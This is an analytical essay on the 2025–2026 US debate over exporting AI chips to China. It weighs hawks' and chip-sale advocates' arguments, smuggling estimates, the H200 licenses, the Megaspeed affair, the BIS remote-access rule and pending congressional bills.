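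The evidence that restricted chips reached DeepSeek is stronger for its later models. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwells, the Nvidia generation barred from sale to China (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* judged that V4, released that year, was probably trained on smuggled Blackwells. In minutes of an investor meeting that leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company needed Huawei's chips less than its rivals did because it could "acquire some noncompliant chips" (ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*).

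Liang is also the person the hawks most like to quote as evidence that the controls hurt. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Heritage quoted him in April and October 2025. DeepSeek's troubles support his claim. The company had to stop accepting new users after R1 became popular, most likely because it lacked the computing power to serve them, and it later delayed a model after technical problems with training on Chinese chips. But CSIS reads too much into another of his remarks. It reports him as saying that the restrictions force Chinese firms to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. In the translated interview, Liang blames weaker model design and training methods for one twofold gap and less efficient use of data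 for another, and he doesn't mention chips in that passage.

Another argument is that the controls made DeepSeek better. AEI's *Lessons from China's DeepSeek* (2025) partly agreed, saying the controls had given China an incentive to use older chips more efficiently. CSIS answers that every AI company wants efficiency because it saves money, and that High-Flyer was obsessed with it before the controls existed. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on many more chips. It is hard to believe that DeepSeek would have been weaker with all the chips it wanted.

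### Which race?

Hawks agree that the United States must win the AI race, but they have several prizes in mind, and these call for different policies.

Kitchen mostly means the most capable models, so he puts hardware first. So do Smith and Burack in their June article. They quote Matt Pottinger of FDD, who believes the first nations to build powerful AI will gain a strategic advantage, and they endorse a comparison with the Manhattan Project. If being first matters this much, denying China computing power is worth a great deal of lost trade.

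*We Should Starve Adversaries of AI Compute*, Sobolik's 2026 reply to an opponent of chip restrictions, focuses mainly on military use. It argues that China has already used American chips for military training. According to FDD's comment to BIS, the Chinese military wants AI to coordinate precision strikes on an enemy's command systems, and it uses AI to simulate battlefield command because its officers lack combat experience. It also wants AI to help with logistics and military hospitals. Much of this doesn't require the world's best model. A Chinese officer can use DeepSeek even if an American model is a year ahead, so a lead in capability gives less protection here than in a race to be first. Chip controls can still limit how many copies of a model the military runs.

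In its comment, FDD is equally worried about world market share. Chinese companies give away capable models so that foreign developers will build on them. Turkel wants the rest of the world to rely on American technology, and Smith and Burack wanted a rule that would spread it among trusted partners. This aim supports selling more chips abroad, and advocates of chip sales cite it too, so hawks who share it have to explain why China should be the exception.

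Feith cares most about what kind of government will have AI. In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) warned that AI gives a state "personalized" power because it can follow one person's voice, movements, purchases and medical records. He asked whether AI would serve systems that restrain power or ones that concentrate it. Turkel makes the same argument, citing China's surveillance of the Uyghurs and DeepSeek's silence about the Tiananmen Square massacre. AEI's February post adds that most countries will get advanced AI only through open models, which anyone can download, so America should offer open models that carry democratic values. Keeping the best American models closed does not advance this aim.

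Two FDD writers thought their colleagues had misunderstood the race. Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argued in FDD's *What DeepSeek taught us about the gaps in US tech strategy* (2025) that China wants to apply technologies cheaply and at scale, and doesn't need to invent them first. They cite a Chinese plan for 2006–2020 that called for the "digestion, absorption, and re-innovation" of imported technology. They thought export controls had not materially slowed China, even in AI. They would keep the controls as one tool, but put more effort into energy, industrial capacity and alliances, and give protecting the American market priority over protecting American technology. CFR's article on V4 gives them some support, since Chinese models by then had more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

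De La Bruyère and Picarsic underestimate how much computing power it takes to apply AI, though. Every answer from a model uses chips, and a popular service needs many of them, as DeepSeek found when it had to turn users away. Li Guojie, a Chinese computer scientist whom CSIS quotes, expects running models to need more computing power than training them. The controls therefore also matter in the race de La Bruyère and Picarsic describe.

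A different objection is that strict controls make sense only if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is near. Smith and Burack thought in June 2025 that good controls could slow China for "at least a few years". In October they described the aim as protecting an American lead during a "critical period", without saying what makes the period critical or when it ends. The Foundation for American Innovation, another right-of-center institute, was more definite in *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls*, which predicted a turning point toward AI beyond human level between 2025 and 2027. If nothing like that happens, a few years' delay matters much less, while a Chinese chip industry that developed under the controls could last for decades.

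But "only" is too strong. Someone who fears a war over Taiwan within ten years has reason to want China's military to have less computing power, whether or not superintelligence arrives. The objection is stronger against hawks whose main aim is market share, because decades of sales could outweigh a short delay.

### AI rules at home

Hawks have written far less about rules for American AI companies. Feith addressed the subject in June 2026 because critics saw a contradiction between strict export controls and light regulation at home. He answered that free enterprise had never required Americans to sell their most sensitive technology to hostile powers, and that the United States would not have sold rockets to the Soviet Union. His argument shows that the two policies are compatible, but not that light regulation is right. Rockets are also an awkward example, since Washington did not leave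 them to the market at home.

His other example was Mythos, a model from Anthropic. Feith called it a warning of how powerful AI-enabled hacking might become and expected similar moments in biology. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos that April because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Feith used the warning to argue for keeping such abilities from China. It could as easily support government tests of American models before release, since an American company built Mythos.

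While at Heritage, Denton and Frederick were concerned with who would write AI standards. Turkel went further and wanted a governance framework shared with allies, along with a global consortium on AI ethics. FDD's comment to BIS proposes nearly the opposite approach, giving chips first to countries whose AI regulation resembles America's. Export controls would then pressure foreign governments to regulate lightly, which fits Kitchen's earlier attack on the European Union's AI Act.

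AEI's February post recommends an article whose title suggests that the veto of California's Senate Bill 1047 could lead to safer AI policies. The bill would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. In the texts discussed here, Kitchen, Turkel, Feith and the Heritage writers do not propose pausing AI development or discuss superintelligence.

People who fear that humans could lose control of AI agree with the hawks that AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous and that computing power is the easiest part of it to control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes part in both groups' debates. Turkel quotes with approval his plan for democracies to gain a lead by denying adversaries chips, and Burack and Rohlman rely on him for DeepSeek's costs.

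Feith fears a hostile government with powerful AI, while those who worry about loss of control fear AI that nobody controls, which would be dangerous in an American laboratory too. This second group values a lead over China mainly because it gives the leader time to slow down and test its models. AEI's February post called for America to "sprint, not stroll", which would use up that time. In 2023 testimony, Kitchen had likewise treated AI's dangers as a reason to stay ahead.

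Goldstein and Salib, scholars of law and philosophy outside the think tanks, drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek's R1 and called for collaboration with China instead of a race. Hawks can reply that the likely partners show little interest in safety. ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, never mentioned the dangers of advanced AI in four hours with investors. But any agreement would be with the Chinese government, which can overrule him.

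## The dispute over selling AI chips to China, April 2025 to December 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump also approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip from Nvidia's previous top generation, in return for a 25 percent share, but he kept the ban on Blackwell chips.

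BIS wrote the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. Until then it had presumed it would deny licenses to sell the chip to China. Under the new rule it would judge each application on its merits if the seller met extra security conditions, showed that American customers had enough supply, and sold no more than half as many of the chips to China as it sold in the United States.

By May 11 BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. These figures come from a House Foreign Affairs Committee report cited in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. The Pentagon says all four have ties to the Chinese military. Nobody has published a count of deliveries.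 According to Feith, China had received no H200s as of April, perhaps because Beijing was discouraging purchases.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies may have been buying Blackwells legally outside China. The 2022 controls covered Chinese firms wherever they were, but the Biden administration made that restriction part of its AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule that May without replacing it, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwells. On May 31, 2026, BIS announced that such sales need a license. Feith asked Congress to find out what had shipped in the meantime and to whom.

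### Megaspeed and the rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also rent the chips. Megaspeed International, based in Singapore, sells them computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. American officials suspect it of diverting some chips into China, which Megaspeed denies. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

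Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 13, 2026, that his department, State, Defense and the U.S. Trade Representative had for months favored adding Megaspeed to an export control list, and that Commerce had not acted (Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Trump suggested three days later that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If he was right, the trade truce did at least as much as Nvidia's lobbying to keep Megaspeed off the list.

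Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 over his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. While he was gone, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" H200s to China. The board reinstated him on November 23 (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On December 1 he told two House committees that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. But the week before, Nvidia Blackwell chips had turned up in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*).

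BIS filed its rule on remote access on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The scandal may have hurried the rule along but did not produce it, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the department was already completing it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, sets out the main changes:

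- Anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million points on BIS's scale of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese customer can still rent roughly 760 of them at one data center without triggering the rule.
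- Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.
- Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.
- Foundries such as Taiwan's TSMC have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. In June Feith had warned of a possible gap here.

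The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after BIS had stopped enforcing it.

Early signs suggest that the rule hurt the cloud business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the consulting firm's research, puts the AI cloud deals delayed or canceled since the rule at $12.58 billion. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models at home, which would make chips inside China, including smuggled ones and H200s, more valuable.

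Bessent considered that enough, saying on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older chips needed no further limits. A week earlier he had said Trump wanted China to receive nothing above the H100, a limit the H200 exceeds. As of early December the administration was therefore stricter about renting Blackwells than about selling H200s. Lutnick has agreed to answer the Senate Banking Committee's questions on December 17, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026).

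### The case for selling

Advocates of chip sales argue first that China's dependence on Nvidia benefits the United States. AI developers write their programs with Nvidia's software, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. The advocates say that as long as Chinese engineers use Nvidia, Washington keeps some influence over what they build, and Huawei has a harder time finding customers. If Washington bans Nvidia's sales to China, they argue, every Chinese AI company must buy from Huawei, which can use the money and feedback to improve its chips and sell them abroad. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a similar argument. Huang told investors in 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

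They also argue that losing sales in China would hurt American companies. Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favors industry, stresses that chip companies fund research from sales, so losing a large market slows later progress. Neil Chilson warned in the Wall Street Journal in May 2026 that limits on high-end exports would make American companies less competitive everywhere and could cause the United States to lose the AI race.

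Advocates of selling the chips also make a diplomatic argument. Beijing can retaliate, and the administration shelved its rule on affiliates of restricted companies after China threatened to do so. Selling H200s is also a fairly small concession, because American buyers already have better chips. Advocates can consider China a threat and still prefer selling it last generation's chips to fighting a trade war.

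Huang has an obvious financial interest in these sales, but that doesn't make him wrong. The weakness in his argument is that it requires Chinese companies to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. Between April and July 2025, Washington blocked the H20 and then allowed it again. In *Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, Jason Hsu supports the H200 decision but thinks this history explains why Beijing showed so little interest in the chip. Chinese firms had learned not to build long-term systems on hardware they might lose. They can still buy Nvidia chips to fill a shortage while they prepare to switch, which would give them American computing power without giving the United States much influence.

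Sobolik answered Chilson's argument about money by quoting Huang, who had said in February 2026 that demand for computing was growing exponentially and called Blackwell "the king of inference", meaning the best chip for running models. A company that can sell nearly everything it makes loses little when it can't sell to one country. The January rule's condition about American supply also suggests that chips were scarce, since it would be unnecessary if they were plentiful. Sobolik's answer is weaker for the long run, because demand could fall and a $50 billion market would then matter much more.

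### Do the controls work?

Feith told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that computing power is the decisive factor in AI and that China has too little of it. He cited estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. China can't make up for this by making more chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expected Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s (a top Blackwell chip) in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's share would be 0.9 to 2.3 percent of the U.S. total, which roughly matches Feith's figure of "1%-2%".

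He then gave a figure from the research group Epoch AI that seems to hurt his case. Epoch estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power. In March federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia. AIAIAI.FYI reports a newer SemiAnalysis figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, that would be about a million chips, which is within Epoch's range but well above its median.

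If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, China had about two million, including about 1.3 million that were not smuggled. With that 1.3 million held fixed, the smuggled share would be 18 percent under the low estimate of smuggling and 55 percent under the high one. A control that lets through anything like this many chips is badly enforced, as Feith acknowledges.

The figure is weaker evidence against his claim that the controls keep China short of computing power. He gives the two sets of numbers in different units, but a B300 has about two and a half times the processing power of an H100, so American production for 2026 comes to roughly 17 million H100-equivalents. Even with smuggled chips included, China's entire stock at the end of 2025 was about 12 percent of that amount.

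The smuggling also suggests that Chinese buyers badly want American chips, since they pay middlemen and risk prosecution to get them when they could wait for Huawei's. Feith goes further and treats it as a sign that the controls are "biting", much as Kitchen did with DeepSeek's workarounds. But smuggling alone can't show how much the controls constrain China, and the number of chips China ends up with is better evidence.

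An H200 has the processing power of an H100 with more memory, so the approvals come to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents by the same conversion. That is more than the median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025, and more than twice the upper estimate for Huawei's 2026 output. If Nvidia and AMD delivered every chip, they would increase China's computing power by over 40 percent. Advocates of the sales can point out that these chips equal only about 5 percent of a year's American production, so the American lead would hardly shrink. That is a reasonable answer to someone who worries about which country builds the best model, but a poor one to Sobolik, who worries about what the Chinese military can do with American chips, because a larger American stock doesn't reduce China's.

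Feith also rejected market share in China as the measure of success. He argued that the United States should want to lead in cloud services, models and applications as well as chips, and that Chinese firms compete in all of these. The license figures support his argument, since Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which all sell cloud services and build models, received 268,000 of the approved chips, about 30 percent.

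### Would China build its own chips anyway?

The best argument for selling the chips is that bans push China to make its own. Feith replied that China came to lead or supply itself in high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, ships, drones and telecommunications, none of which faced comparable American controls. Beijing wanted self-reliance long before October 2022. He concluded that looser controls would subsidize a Chinese chip industry rather than prevent one.

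His examples show that China can become self-reliant without controls. To show that controls don't speed this up, he would need to compare the same industry with and without them, and no such comparison exists. A ban plausibly helps Huawei by giving it customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

The examples do more to weaken the argument that chip sales would keep China dependent. China bought high-speed trains from foreign companies for years, but it required them to share their technology and then built its own.

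Huawei's chip sales are currently limited by manufacturing capacity, because it can't get the best machines. Chinese AI companies complain constantly of shortages, so Huawei could probably sell many more chips than it can make. Feith's clearest example of a successful export control is the one on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest chip patterns. The United States and the Netherlands have worked together since 2019 to keep the machines that do this out of China. While Huawei remains short of capacity, an H200 sold in China mostly adds to the country's supply of chips and doesn't replace a Huawei sale. Once Huawei can make enough good chips, the advocates of selling to China will have a stronger case, because Nvidia would then be competing with Huawei for orders and a ban would help Huawei grow.

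This is why Feith thinks chipmaking equipment may be the most important export-control issue. China still buys large amounts of it from Dutch and Japanese suppliers, and from American firms that ship from plants abroad. Allowing H200 sales but cutting off this equipment might slow Huawei more than blocking the chips and letting the equipment through.

### Disagreement inside the institutes

Hsu, a senior fellow at Hudson like Feith and Sobolik, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the H200, calling the lifting of restrictions "a sensible judgment". He argued that AI competition has moved from training models to deploying them in factories, government offices and military units, and that trained models can run on weaker hardware if there is enough of it. He sees China's real constraints now as electricity, data centers, cooling and the ability to organize large projects, and considers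 denying it a particular chip "a speed bump". He would aim controls at advanced training systems, very large computing clusters, and military, surveillance and intelligence uses.

He is right that a country needs more than chips to use AI. But if deployment depends on large quantities of decent hardware, the H200 is the kind of chip to worry about, and Huawei's small output is a serious handicap. It is also odd to stress electricity as a constraint, since Feith lists enormous energy resources among China's strengths. Hsu's proposal would also cover some of the sales he defends. Tencent's 150,000 H200s would make a very large cluster if the company put them in one place, and the Pentagon has already linked Tencent to China's military.

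Derek Scissors of AEI, who had already criticized Trump's first-term China policy, called the president a "China Dove". Bessent's complaint about Megaspeed fits Scissors's old suspicion that Commerce favors exporters, though Trump attributed the delay to diplomacy. At Heritage, Smith and Burack published their argument against "supercharging" China's AI two months before Trump approved H200 sales to China.

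Feith also disagrees with FDD's Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, who doubt that the controls have materially slowed China. The production figures support Feith on chips, but they don't show how far a chip shortage holds back Chinese industry, which is the two FDD writers' main concern.

### The bills in Congress

Hawks have turned to Congress because the administration can approve sales of Blackwell chips to China as well as H200s. Feith urged senators to pass six bills, including the four below.

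| Bill | What it would do | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Write limits on exports of the most capable chips to adversaries into law; make Commerce notify Congress and certify sensitive licenses before approving them; speed up exports to allies | In the Senate's annual defense bill since July 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers add technical measures that detect when chips go to unauthorized countries or users | Pending in the Senate |
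| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export-control law to renting chips through the cloud | Passed the House; pending in the Senate |
| MATCH Act | Press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, and if they refuse, apply American rules to foreign machines that rely on American technology | Pending in the Senate |

The Overwatch Act would change the most. BIS now tells Congress about H200 licenses after the fact, and the president can loosen a control in a trade negotiation at any time. The bill would make such decisions slower and more public. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got it into the Senate's defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so the proposal has a better chance there than alone, but the House and Senate still have to agree on a final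 text.

BIS's November rule already does much of what the Remote Access Security Act is meant to do, but indirectly, by requiring a license for the chips when the supplier knows how a data center will use them. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about earlier data center deals could be challenged. A statute would give the agency firmer authority over renting out access to the chips, and a later administration could not repeal it on its own.

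Nvidia has voluntarily moved toward the Chip Security Act. The day before Huang's interview, it said it would make cloud companies that rent out its chips use a tool to verify who and where their users are. It also promised to support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). Voluntary checks cover only the customers Nvidia knows about, while smugglers buy through front companies.

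The MATCH Act covers the chipmaking machines that limit Huawei's output, but it is the hardest measure to carry out because it could mean coercing allies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose department would have to persuade the Dutch and the Japanese to cooperate, told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping the American lead.

On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limits on chip exports (CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026)). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any of these bills not enacted by then will have to be reintroduced.
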